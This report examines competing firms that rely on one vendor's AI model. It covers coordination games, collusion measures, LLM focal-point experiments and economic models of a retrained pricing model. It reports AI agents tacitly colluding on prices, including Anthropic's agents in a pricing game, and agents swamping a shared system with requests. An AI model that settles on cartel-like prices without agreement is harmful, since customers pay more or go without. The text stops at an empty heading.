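# Shared AI models across competing firms: coordination gains and collusion risk

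## What changes when competing firms use one vendor's model

Competing firms often take advice from the same software. Landlords, hotels and petrol stations buy programs that recommend prices, and a vendor that serves one firm in a town may also serve its rivals. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, describes the usual arrangement. A firm pays a fee and hands over its data, the vendor trains a pricing algorithm on its clients' data, and the firm then decides whether to charge the recommended price. Some of the newest tools run on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that many products and agents are built on. A shared model is one vendor's AI model that two or more competing firms use.

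How far firms rely on such models to set prices is uncertain. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 90 percent of retail executives at Fortune 500 companies had begun to experiment with generative AI, and OpenAI's statement that year that 92 percent of Fortune 500 companies used its products. Neither figure measures how many firms let a model set prices. A clearer case is Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, where a language model recommends prices to sellers in real time.

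Competing firms that take advice from the same source will tend to make similar choices. Whether this is desirable depends on the decision, as two small games show.

### The standards game and the price game

Two equipment makers must each choose a technical standard, A or B, without knowing the other's choice. Their products sell only if they are compatible with each other. Each cell gives Firm 1's profit, then Firm 2's.

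| | Firm 2 chooses A | Firm 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 chooses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two firms want to choose the same standard but don't care which one, so their payoffs give them no reason to pick one over another. If each tosses a coin to choose between two standards, they match half the time. If each picks at random from five, they match one time in five. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that with n options, a player acting alone can guarantee no better than a 1/n chance of matching. Both firms therefore benefit from anything that makes them favor the same option. If they ask the same model the same question and follow its answer, they match every time, provided the model always answers that question the same way.

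The two firms now each choose a high or a low price for competing products. The numbers come from one case of a game that Cao and Hu use.

| | Firm 2 prices high | Firm 2 prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 prices high** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Firm 1 prices low** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

Here a firm earns more by pricing low, whatever its rival does. If the rival prices high, the firm earns 3.5 instead of 3, and if the rival prices low, it earns 2 instead of 1.5. Two firms that reason separately therefore both price low and earn 2 each, although both would prefer to earn 3. Customers get the low price because each firm has an incentive to undercut the other.

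If both firms use the same adviser, they either both price high or both price low. The record of the two recommendations will show that the high price yields a profit of 3 and the low price a profit of 2. Matching does not by itself lead to the high price, since the firms can also match on the low one. But it removes the reason to price low, which was the extra profit a firm made by undercutting the other.

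Neither table includes customers. Buyers of equipment usually gain when the products work together, so a match in the standards game harms nobody. In the price game, the same tendency to choose alike raises the firms' profit at the expense of buyers, who pay more or go without.

There are also decisions in which sameness hurts the firms themselves. Employers who screen the same applicants with the same noisy test all make the same mistakes. Ballestero and colleagues call success in choosing differently "coordinated divergence", and they show that two users of one deterministic algorithm, given the same input, get the best possible result in a matching game and the worst possible result in its mirror image. (In their experiments copies of one language model agreed 72 percent of the time when matching paid, against 31 percent for people.)

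### Competitive prices, monopoly prices and collusion

Real firms choose among many prices, so economists need benchmarks. At the competitive price, or Nash price, no firm can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price maximises the firms' combined profit. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms sell similar but distinct products, each unit costs 1 to make, and customers may also buy nothing. The competitive price is 1.33, which is above cost because customers do not treat the products as identical, and each firm earns 0.08 per round. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each firm earns 0.20.

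As in the price game, each firm is tempted to undercut the others, and high prices hurt customers. If three firms hold their price at 2.05 and the fourth cuts to 1.50, the fourth raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduces each of the others' to 0.08. About 2 percent of customers buy nothing at the competitive price, compared with about 24 percent at the monopoly price. Those lost sales are waste, in addition to the extra money that the remaining customers pay the firms.

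In this market firms compete on price, which economists call Bertrand competition. In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and total output determines the market price. Colluding firms then produce less, which affects buyers in much the same way as colluding on price. Results from one setting do not always hold in the other. For example, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* that whether firms gain by sharing information depends partly on which kind of competition a model assumes.

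Collusion is conduct by rivals that keeps prices above the competitive level at customers' expense. It is explicit if the firms agree on it and tacit if they arrive at it without an agreement. In an example of tacit collusion from *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021), two firms independently decide to answer any price cut with a larger temporary cut of their own. Once both know this, neither has much reason to cut prices first. United States law outright forbids agreements to fix prices but generally does not prohibit tacit collusion.

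Many economists use the word "collusion" more strictly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, reserve it for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment, because software may also price high when it has failed to find its most profitable strategy, and firms would soon drop such software. By contrast, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) treats any profit above the competitive level as a sign of collusion.

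Shared models complicate this dispute. Two firms might both charge 2.05 because they followed the same recommendation, with no threat behind the price and no mistake by either firm. Under the strict definition they are not colluding, even though their customers pay exactly what a cartel would charge. Under the wider definition they are, but the weakness of that definition is that a high price alone does not show what keeps it high or how long it will last.

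To compare markets of different sizes and costs, researchers use a collusion index, which Calvano and colleagues introduced:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means full monopoly profit. If the four firms in Lee's market earned 0.14 each, the index would be (0.14 − 0.08) ÷ (0.20 − 0.08), or 0.5. In the price game, the index is 1 when both firms price high, 0 when both price low, and 0.5 when one prices high and the other low. Because it describes the market as a whole, the index doesn't show that in this last case the firm that priced high earns less than it would under competition.

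The profit index can also mislead because profit falls once prices rise past the monopoly level and customers leave. A low or negative index may therefore mean that prices are too high even for the sellers. With Lee's demand formula, a common price of 2.71 gives a profit per firm of about 0.08 and an index near 0, the same score as perfect competition. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* calls pricing above the monopoly level irrational, but software sometimes does it, so Lee reports a price index beside the profit index.

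Some studies, including *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), compute the index from prices alone. Their values can't be compared directly with those computed from profits. If all four of Lee's firms charged 1.69, halfway between the benchmarks, the price version would be 0.5 and the profit version about 0.67.

### Four things that sharing a model can mean

When people say that two firms "use the same AI," they may mean any of at least four very different arrangements. Each aligns the firms' decisions in a different way.

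**The same base model.** Two firms may buy different products from different sellers that depend on the same foundation model. Both firms are then exposed to the habits that model picked up in training. Cao and Hu represent these habits as a hidden preference for high or low prices that affects the advice to both firms. Lee adds that sharing a model can also help rivals coordinate strategically. Rivals who cannot talk need a focal point, a price that stands out enough for each of them, or their models, to choose it independently. They must also predict how the others will react to a price cut. Both tasks are easier when the rivals' software follows the same decision rule.

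Firms that share a model behave less alike when each has its own instructions, settings and private data. But buying from a different vendor does not guarantee different advice. Cao and Hu observe that developers train smaller models to imitate the leading ones, and that all of these models are trained on heavily overlapping texts.

**Firms that use the same configured product** share its instructions and settings as well as the model. This arrangement comes closest to the case in which Ballestero and colleagues prove a perfect match, but their proof also requires identical inputs and no randomness. Two real shops have different inputs because they differ in costs, stock and location. Firms can partly control randomness through temperature, a setting that governs how much a language model's answers vary. Cao and Hu argue that firms have good business reasons to set it close to zero, since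 they want advice they can reproduce and explain.

A vendor may train its model on records from several competitors. Each recommendation then reflects information about rivals that a firm could not have known, although Harrington thinks it unrealistic that a client could work backwards from a recommended price to a competitor's confidential figures. If the pooled results show that high prices went with high profits, a model retrained on them may also recommend high prices more often to all the sellers.

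It is less clear whether foundation models receive such data. Cao and Hu cite default data-sharing in Google's Gemini app and in Anthropic's consumer terms, and xAI's offer of $150 a month in credit to developers who share their usage. These examples are evidence that vendors collect conversations, but they do not establish that a retailer's prices and profits reach the next version of the model.

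**One objective for all clients.** A vendor may also choose its recommendations to serve a single goal across every firm it advises. The recommendations can differ from firm to firm. For example, a vendor could send ten hotels ten different room rates and still keep every rate above the competitive level. Lawyers call coordination through a common partner a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as hub and the rivals as spokes. Dorner therefore distinguishes a vendor that runs one central algorithm on rivals' sensitive data from one that only gives every firm the same learning algorithm.

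Much depends on the vendor's goal. A vendor that maximises its clients' joint profit behaves like a cartel manager, but one that maximises its own licence income may not. In the model in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025), the second kind of vendor leaves the average price unchanged. According to the paper's disclosure, a defendant in litigation over this kind of software had retained Harrington, and no one connected with the case funded the study. The routes to harm that Harrington lists include price-fixing agreements, harmful exchanges of information, and a vendor acting alone, without its clients' request or knowledge.

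Much of the evidence covers only part of this range. In Lee's experiment, each firm has its own copy of a base model, with the same instructions and no common owner of the results. Field studies of rent and fuel software examine commercial products, where pooled data and the vendor's objective may both matter. A finding about a rent-setting service is therefore weak evidence about two shops that consult the same chatbot, and vice versa.

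### Coordination gains and forecasting gains

Much of what pricing software offers has nothing to do with matching what rivals do. A hotel that learns early of a trade fair can profit by raising its rates in time, whether or not the hotel next door uses the same program. This is a forecasting gain, the benefit one firm gets from predicting demand or costs better, whatever its rivals do. Harrington uses this point against plaintiffs who argue that a firm would give a vendor confidential data only if it expected its competitors to do the same. Better pricing alone can make sharing the data worthwhile. The benefit may shrink when rivals subscribe too, but there is no reason to think it disappears.

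A coordination gain is the benefit firms or society get when separate decision-makers choose actions that fit together. No firm can get this benefit alone, so in the standards game, a model provides no benefit if only one of the two firms consults it.

Studies of pricing software mostly measure forecasting gains, or a mixture of those gains and weaker competition. If landlords earn more after they adopt a program, the increase could come from better predictions or from less incentive to undercut competitors. Harrington and Ortner sensibly propose comparing the vendor's prices with those that firms would have set independently if each could track demand equally well. Any remaining difference comes from having one party design the prices for everyone. This comparison is easy to make in a theoretical model but hard to make in a real city, because the landlords never built independent algorithms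 whose prices could be observed.

Customers do not necessarily share in a forecasting gain. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* analyses a vendor whose product makes prices follow demand more closely without reducing competition. Industry profit still rises, and consumers are worse off. Harm to customers is therefore not enough to establish collusion, nor are higher profits enough to establish a coordination gain.

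Firms may sometimes give up accuracy to coordinate with a rival. In the model of Jo and colleagues, a firm will in some conditions choose an algorithm whose errors resemble its rival's over the most accurate one, because a missed discount costs little if the rival misses it too. The desire for better forecasts does not easily explain that choice.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The tension between welcome and unwelcome matching is a topic in cooperative AI, the study of how to build AI systems that help people and machines solve problems of cooperation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents want and by whether outsiders want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to choose compatible actions. Conflict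 occurs when agents whose goals differ but overlap miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in ways outsiders don't want, and markets are the standard case.

The main risk in the standards game is miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues illustrate with a small driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian practice. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for unmodified copies. Because the experimenters deliberately trained the copies to clash, the results don't measure how often real products would disagree. They do show that competent agents with the same goal can still get in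 each other's way, and that a common starting point can prevent this.

The price game is harder to classify. If we count only the two firms, the low-price outcome is a conflict in the report's sense, because each earned 2 when both could have earned 3. If we also count the customers, the low-price outcome is how the market should work, and it would be a failure if the firms escaped it. The payoffs alone don't show whether the players should cooperate. The same numbers could describe two fishing fleets on one lake, with "high price" meaning a small catch and "low price" a large one. Each fleet would again get 3 if both held back, but nearly everyone would want them to do so, because large catches would empty the lake.

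This is why a model's general willingness to cooperate doesn't reliably predict its effect on a market. Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent that meets a near-copy of itself could reason: the copy will probably choose as I do, so if I cooperate, it will too. Two fishing agents that reasoned this way would avoid overfishing the lake, but two pricing agents would charge 3-for-3 prices without communicating, and it would be hard to say whether they had colluded explicitly or tacitly. Hammond and colleagues expect that distinction to break down for AI systems, whose decisions can become correlated not only through communication but also through a common cause, such as two firms using the same model.

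## Experiments on matching without communication

A shared model can help firms coordinate only if its copies give the same answer when matching benefits the firms. Researchers test this with games like the standards game, which leave out almost everything else about a market.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling popularized games in which players try to make the same choice without communicating in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In the best-known one, two strangers must meet in New York City but cannot tell each other where they will go. Any place works if both choose it, yet many people choose the same one. Schelling argued that some options, called focal points, stand out, and that each player can expect the other to notice them.

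Which choice stands out depends on what the players have in common. In *Thomas Schelling*, a 2005 interview with Steelman, Schelling said that when students in the 1950s were asked where in New York they would try to meet someone they couldn't contact, a large share chose the information desk at Grand Central Station. Men and women in New England mostly attended separate colleges then, so couples met in New York, and their trains all arrived at Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer.

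The question first occurred to Schelling on a road trip with two college friends, after they lost one another in San Antonio. Each spent an afternoon working out, without discussing it, where to go if they got separated in another city, and all three chose the main post office. Every city had only one, and any police officer could give directions to it. The town hall met the same conditions, but the friends had arranged to collect letters from home at post offices along the way.

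Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains the idea using Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player gains by changing only their own choice. Many games have several equilibria, and anything that draws the players' attention to one can lead them to expect it and therefore play it, even if it is a bad one. In Myerson's example, two people get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive, but someone who is friendly to an aggressive partner gets 0. If everyone expects aggression, a person who alone tries being friendly gets 0 instead of 20, so the bad outcome persists. Firms that follow the same model could settle on a poor technical standard in the same way.

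Copies of a language model have the same training, so they have more in common than the friends Schelling tested. The experiments measure how much this helps the copies match each other's choices without communicating.

### Picking, matching and differing

Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States twelve open-ended questions, which included naming a city, a color, a car manufacturer and a positive number. Each person played one of three versions. In the first, any valid answer would do. In the second, people could earn a one-dollar bonus by giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and in the third by giving a different one. The researchers then put the questions to 16 language models, 50 times for each question and version, in separate conversations with no shared memory, which produced 28,800 answers. The models' instructions described the reward, but the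 models received no money.

The results are agreement rates averaged over the twelve questions. The agreement rate is the percentage of random pairs of players who give the same answer.

| | Any answer will do | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| **Two copies of one model** | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| **Pairs of different models** | 36 | 52 | 8 |

All 16 models matched their own copies more often than people matched each other, in all three versions. The models' most common answers sometimes differed from people's. When matching was rewarded, 98 percent of the models' answers to the car question were Toyota, while the most common human answer was Ford, at 47 percent.

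The averages cover wide differences between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted well to the reward. Its copies agreed 61 percent of the time when any answer would do, 85 percent when matching was rewarded and 12 percent when differing was rewarded. Copies of Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, agreed 92, 92 and 93 percent of the time in the same three conditions, so the reward made practically no difference to its answers.

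The answers date from November 2025, and none of today's leading models took part. The published figures give some reason to think that newer models would be better at giving different answers when that is the goal. Ten of the 16 models tested were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. When the game rewarded different answers, copies of these models still agreed 17 percent of the time on average, compared with 44 percent for the other six models (or 34 percent without Gemma 3). In the matching game the two groups were close, at a little over 70 and 75 percent. The groups differ in more than reasoning, though, so this comparison cannot establish that reasoning is the cause.

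### Baseline sameness and the response to incentives

Two models can agree because they have the same default tendencies or because each responds to what it predicts the other will do. Ballestero and colleagues use "primary algorithmic monoculture" for how similar the models are when neither similarity nor difference is rewarded. "Strategic algorithmic monoculture" is how much the models raise or lower that similarity when they are rewarded for doing so. The first version of the game measures primary monoculture, and the change in similarity from that version to the other two measures strategic monoculture.

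On these numbers, the models' lead over people at matching comes from the baseline, where any answer would do. Copies of a model started 44 points ahead of people, and the prospect of a reward raised agreement by 14 points among copies and 17 points among people. However, this calculation depends on how the models were instructed. The researchers told them to think thoroughly in the matching and differing games but not in the baseline. When the researchers added that instruction to the baseline for the 14 models still available, agreement between copies fell from 57 to 45 percent. Measured from this lower baseline, the reward raised agreement by nearly 30 points.

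Individual answers also show that the models did more than repeat their usual answers. Asked for any positive number, they mostly gave 7 or 42, and only 6 percent of answers were 1. When matching was rewarded, 79 percent of answers were 1. The number 1 is the kind of focal point Schelling had in mind, since many numbers are lucky or famous but only one is the smallest positive whole number.

Ballestero and colleagues also had another language model classify the models' written reasoning. Reasoning about the partner's likely choice, or about which answer was uniquely prominent, was 68 percentage points more common in the matching game than at baseline. In the differing game, reasoning about obscure answers and other ways to avoid matching the partner increased by the same amount, but agreement fell by only 31 points. The models often described the right strategy for differing and still gave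 the same answer as their copies.

### Why sameness helps one game and hurts the other

A model whose answers vary can be described by the probability of each answer. Multiplying two models' probabilities for each answer and adding the products gives their agreement rate. If a model answers A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, two copies of it agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If the second model has the opposite tendency, the rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. With a reward of 1 for success, each player's expected payoff is the agreement rate in the matching game and one minus the agreement rate in the differing game. Each player in the first pair therefore expects to earn 0.36 more than a player in the second pair in the matching game, and 0.36 less in the differing game.

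Players who are trying to give different answers can do well by having different tendencies or by choosing at random. A player who picks uniformly at random from n options will differ from any partner with probability (n − 1)/n, which is 80 percent for five options and 99 percent for a hundred. Two copies with identical probabilities cannot beat that figure, because they have no way to settle which one takes A and which takes B. Two different programs can differ every time if one always answers A and the other always answers B.

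Ordinary players should therefore find it much easier to differ than to match. People did, succeeding 96 percent of the time at differing and 31 percent at matching. Copies of a model succeeded about equally often at both, with 73 percent at differing and 72 percent at matching.

Ballestero and colleagues asked 14 of the models to list 100 valid answers, or all of them if there were fewer, and then choose one at random. Most produced long lists easily, so they didn't lack alternatives. Agreement between copies fell to 12 percent, compared with 26 percent for the same models in the ordinary version of the game that rewarded differing. Truly random choice from such lists would have given about 2 percent, so the models were still poor at choosing at random, but they did much better than when left to their own methods. One likely reason they agreed more often on their own is that copies looking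 for an unusual answer think of the same ones. When the goal was to differ, the models' most common shape was a pentagon, with 20 percent of answers.

### Changing the model, the settings or the partner

Competing firms may use models from different vendors. Pairs of different models agreed less than pairs of copies in all three versions, but still more than people did. When the game rewarded different answers, replacing a model's copy with a different model cut agreement from 27 to 8 percent. The same change lowered agreement in the matching game by 20 points. Pairs that gave similar answers at baseline also tended to do so in the other two games, as the probability calculation would suggest.

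Changing the temperature, a model's randomness setting, produced the same trade-off. Ballestero and colleagues ran ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. Higher temperatures reduced agreement between copies in every version, which helped when they had to differ and hurt when they had to match. Lower temperatures had the opposite effect. Even at the highest temperatures, people were still better than the models at differing and worse at matching. A firm that wants more variety from a model can therefore get only part of it by raising the temperature.

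Personas are another common way to vary a model's answers. The researchers gave models short descriptions of 50 of the human subjects, with their age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education, and asked the models to answer as those people. Copies of the same model then behaved more like people but were still significantly worse than people at differing. Across all pairs of models, the personas reduced success at matching without improving it at differing. This suggests that two firms using the same assistant would gain little independence by giving it different personas.

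Information about the partner mattered even less. In the main experiment, each model was told that the other player was another language model. Telling it instead that the other player was an identical copy raised agreement by 1.7 points in the matching game and lowered it by 2.0 points in the differing game. Telling it that the other player was a person did not significantly change matching and raised unwanted agreement by 1.2 points. The models' written reasoning changed to fit the new partner, but their answers barely changed. A firm's model may therefore match a rival's without any information about which model the rival uses, which matters to anyone looking for evidence of an agreement between the firms.

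### Where people match better than models

A second set of experiments used questions on which people have strong shared expectations. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with about 50 people from earlier studies in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city's study used 14 multiple-choice questions. Participants had to pick any option, guess what a partner had picked, or coordinate with the partner. Each model attempted every question 30 times in each of three random orderings of the options.

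The score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. In the main comparison, which combined seven Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models, the models scored higher than people when free to pick any option. Their advantage narrowed when they had to guess or coordinate. They did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

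The gaps between people and models were largest on three Nottingham questions. Given five times of the week, people who wanted to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. From a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida, but the models tended to choose whichever option came first. From a list of prizes that included champagne, chocolate, money and nothing, most people chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly worse than when they were not trying to match.

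The preference for the first option matters for firms because two firms that give the same model the same options in a different order could get different answers and fail to match. Ballestero and colleagues avoided this problem by asking open-ended questions instead of listing options.

Aharon and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models at low, medium and high levels of reasoning, and found that more reasoning did not improve matching and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option anyway. When it had to choose from a list of years that included 2000, the natural focal point for many people, it often chose 1978 if given high reasoning and a reminder about local culture, because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year. Longer reasoning can turn up arguments for more answers, which helps only if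 the other player finds the same arguments.

Using models from a single family helped because their answers varied less, though it is unclear by how much. Aharon and colleagues write that people still did better on the Nottingham questions when they had to guess or coordinate, but their table gives coordination averages of 2.50 for the Llama models, 2.14 for the Qwen models and 2.18 for people. Both the text and the table are consistent with a common family improving matching, but the Llama average conflicts with the claim that people remain ahead.

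A short instruction worked better than extra reasoning. When the researchers told the models that they and their partners came from Nottingham, and instructed them to choose what people from there would like, the combined group of models coordinated as well as people or better. The coordination score rose to 4.74 on the question about times of the week, but the instruction did not help with the list of states. It gave the models a common point of reference, but someone had to know which one to use.

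These differences also affect mixed groups. When Aharon and colleagues combined people's answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model, without special instructions, the coordination score was 0.54 lower than for people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham questions. A firm that adopts a model while its partners still rely on human judgment could therefore become harder to coordinate with.

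### Agents that all do the same thing

In these games a model gives one short answer. Longer tasks give AI agents more room to vary, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases in which agents running on the same Claude model acted alike. In one experiment, 30 agents began work on the same computer game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that left the subject open, agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

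Such sameness can be wasteful. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which produces images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. They then ran into similar problems. In another experiment, the agents shared a computer system with limited capacity, and each tried to get its own jobs through by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

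Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the price game, with defecting in place of pricing low. The agents could talk to each other. They all adopted the same strategy and then defected simultaneously, which sharply reduced their rewards. This shows that near-copies don't always cooperate, and identical sellers could likewise all cut their prices together. In a separate pricing game, however, Anthropic's agents colluded.

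These cases are weaker evidence than the two sets of games because Anthropic presents them as examples, without a human comparison group and mostly without saying how many runs it did. It also expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. As a remedy, it suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common practices. But the agents that built ray tracers and compilers could already communicate, so a forum alone may not be enough.

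### From matching games to firms

The matching games measure how well models can match answers, not profit or whether anyone outside the game is better off. All valid answers in the open-ended games earn the same reward, so the results cannot show whether a model would lead firms to the better or worse of two standards. The differing game shows that copies of a model have trouble giving different answers, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm, which depends on the decision. The harm is much greater when two employers misjudge the same applicants (the example Ballestero and colleagues use) than when two strangers name the same flower.

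The comparison with people also depends on a ban on communication, which firms rarely face. People matched only 31 percent of the time because they could not talk. With a single message, two people could agree on a city and match every time. Firms that need compatible products can hold a meeting, join a standards body or copy whichever company moved first. For a decision as large as a charging plug, the models' 41-point lead over people is therefore little evidence of how much a shared model would improve coordination. The gain is more plausible for small, frequent choices that firms would not hold a meeting about, such as the format in which two companies' agents exchange an order.

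Prices are the important exception, because competing firms cannot legally agree on them. Matching without communicating is most useful where communication is impossible or illegal, so the experiments give more reason to worry about prices than to expect large gains in compatibility.

Setting prices differs from matching labels because a seller at a high price gains by undercutting its rival, whereas two players who both want to match have no reason to depart from a focal point. Firms with different costs will also prefer different prices, and in laboratory studies with people, focal points work less reliably when the players disagree about which outcome is best. However, real sellers can watch each other's prices and respond over many rounds, so they do not have to match at the first attempt and can punish a rival that undercuts them.

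One game in the study by Aharon and colleagues comes a little closer to a market because the players' interests conflict. Two players see a board with disks of different values and decide separately who should get each disk. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Pairs of people earned an average combined total of 51.5 points. When the researchers put a GPT-oss model in one seat and matched its choices with those of the human players, the total was 60.8. The model earned 29.1 of that, compared with 23.8 for people in the same seat. A simple program that gave each disk to the nearest player raised the total to 65.6, while one that claimed every disk for itself lowered it to 26.4.

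If the disks were customers, assigning each one to the nearest seller would divide the market without communication. The players' higher total would then not be evidence of a benefit to society, because the game gives the disks no payoff.

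## Economic models of a shared pricing algorithm

The matching experiments measure how often copies of a model agree. Economic models assume that agreement, or a vendor's ability to create it, and work out its effect on prices. A shared model might give rivals the same price advice, or make the same mistakes for each of them about which customers will pay more. Its vendor might also design it with all its clients in mind. The theories differ most on why a seller would keep charging a high price when undercutting would earn it more.

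### Correlated advice

Suppose both firms in the price game ask the same model every week which price to charge. Whatever advice one firm gets, its rival gets the same advice with probability a. A firm that follows high-price advice earns 3 with probability a and 1.5 otherwise, or 1.5 + 1.5a on average. A firm that follows low-price advice earns 2 with probability a and 3.5 otherwise, or 3.5 − 1.5a on average. Following high-price advice therefore earns more on average once a exceeds 2/3. If a is 0.5, the averages are 2.25 for high-price advice and 2.75 for low-price advice. If a is 0.9, they are 2.85 and 2.15.

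Cao and Hu use this comparison to build a theory of what a language model learns. In each round, the model is in either a high-price or a low-price mode, which the sellers cannot see. Its "preference" is the probability of the high-price mode. Its output fidelity is the probability that a recommendation matches the mode, ranging from 0.5, where the advice is pure noise, to 1. Both sellers' recommendations come from the same mode, but noise affects each one independently. With a fidelity of 0.85 and a preference of 0.5, the sellers get the same advice with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745.

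After each batch of rounds, the vendor retrains the model on both sellers' prices and profits. The model's preference for high prices rises if they brought a higher average profit than low prices, and falls if they brought a lower one. The rule adds a multiple of the estimated profit gap to the log-odds of the preference, so the same gap changes the preference most near 0.5 and very little near 0 or 1.

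Whether this process can settle on high prices depends on a critical fidelity:

critical fidelity = ½ × (1 + √((2 − r) ÷ r))

Each firm earns 2r when both price high, so r is 1.5 in the price game and the critical fidelity is about 0.789. With an even preference, that fidelity makes the two recommendations agree exactly two-thirds of the time, as in the simpler calculation. The firms' advice has to match more closely when they gain less from pricing high together. If r were 1.2, they would earn 2.4 each at the high price, and the critical fidelity would be about 0.91.

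Below the critical fidelity, the preference for high prices falls to zero from any starting point. Above it, there are two stable outcomes. At a fidelity of 0.85, a preference that starts below 0.154 falls to zero, and one that starts higher ends at 0.846. The preference doesn't settle any higher because, when the high-price mode is very common, a seller that gets low-price advice is usually facing a rival with a high price and earns 3.5. At a fidelity of exactly 1, sellers never receive conflicting advice, and the preference rises to 1 from any starting point between 0 and 1.

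With a fidelity of 0.85 and a preference of 0.846, each firm prices high about 74 percent of the time, which gives a collusion index of 0.74. Cao and Hu note that the occasional low prices would make such a market harder to tell from a competitive one. Their competitive outcome also includes some high prices, because noise produces a high-price recommendation 15 percent of the time even when the preference is zero.

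Small training batches give a noisy estimate of which price earns more, so chance can push the model from one outcome to the other. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations at each of four batch sizes, with a fidelity of 0.85 and an even starting preference. The share of runs that ended in collusion was 15 percent with one round per batch, 70 percent with 4, 95 percent with 16 and 100 percent with 64. They infer that infrequent retraining raises the risk of collusion, and they say major model releases are 6 to 12 months apart. A vendor with many client shops that reprice daily would collect far more than 64 rounds per batch even if it retrained every week. But larger batches make the outcome depend more on the starting preference, so they also make a model that starts below 0.154 more certain to end up recommending low prices.

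Cao and Hu expect real models to start above that line, since business texts describe how profitable coordinated pricing is. They cite experiments by Robinson and Burden in which language models cooperated about 98 percent of the time when a game resembled a real business situation and 37 percent when the same game was set in an imaginary world. These results are only indirect evidence of how a model would advise a shopkeeper on prices.

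### What the sellers have to share

The shared mode is a strong assumption because it requires the model to make one random draw for both sellers. Two separate conversations with a chatbot reflect the same tendencies but involve separate random draws. If a model recommends the high price 80 percent of the time, independently in each conversation, two sellers get the same advice 68 percent of the time. But the chance that a seller's rival is advised to price high is 80 percent whatever advice the seller itself gets. High-price advice then earns 2.7 on average and low-price advice 3.2, so retraining would push the model toward low prices.

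A high agreement rate is therefore not enough. Something must also move the advice to both sellers in the same direction in the same week, such as a holiday or a piece of news that leads the model to favor high prices for everyone who asks. This is most plausible when firms set the temperature near zero, because differences in advice then come mainly from differences in what the sellers type.

A more basic objection is that a seller could ignore the advice. Pricing low earns 0.5 more than pricing high whatever the rival does, so a seller told to price high would earn more by undercutting. The retraining rule misses this because it compares rounds in which a seller priced high with rounds in which it priced low. The high-price rounds look better because the rival was usually pricing high too. A vendor would discover the gain from undercutting if it changed one seller's advice at random and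 left the rival's alone. The collusive result therefore depends on sellers delegating their pricing and on the vendor learning from correlations.

Cao and Hu defend delegation on the grounds that overriding the software takes an analyst's time, disrupts automated systems and makes it harder to judge how well the software works. They also argue that partial obedience doesn't change the model in any essential way, because a seller who sometimes sets its own price has the same effect as lower fidelity. By that reasoning, if the advice were perfectly consistent, sellers would have to replace about 42 percent of it with coin tosses to bring fidelity below the critical level. This argument applies to sellers who deviate at random. Nothing in the model stops a seller from accepting every low-price recommendation and undercutting every high one, which it has an incentive to do.

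*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gives some reason to take the objection seriously. In its market experiment, people could use an algorithm that played highly collusive strategies, either by outsourcing their pricing to it or by receiving its recommendations. In the first of five repeated games, prices were higher with outsourcing than without any algorithm. But as people gained experience, prices fell with outsourcing and rose in the market without an algorithm. By the last game, prices were highest where nobody had access to the algorithm. Participants could choose whether to use the algorithm, whereas Cao and Hu assume no such choice.

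### Correlated predictions

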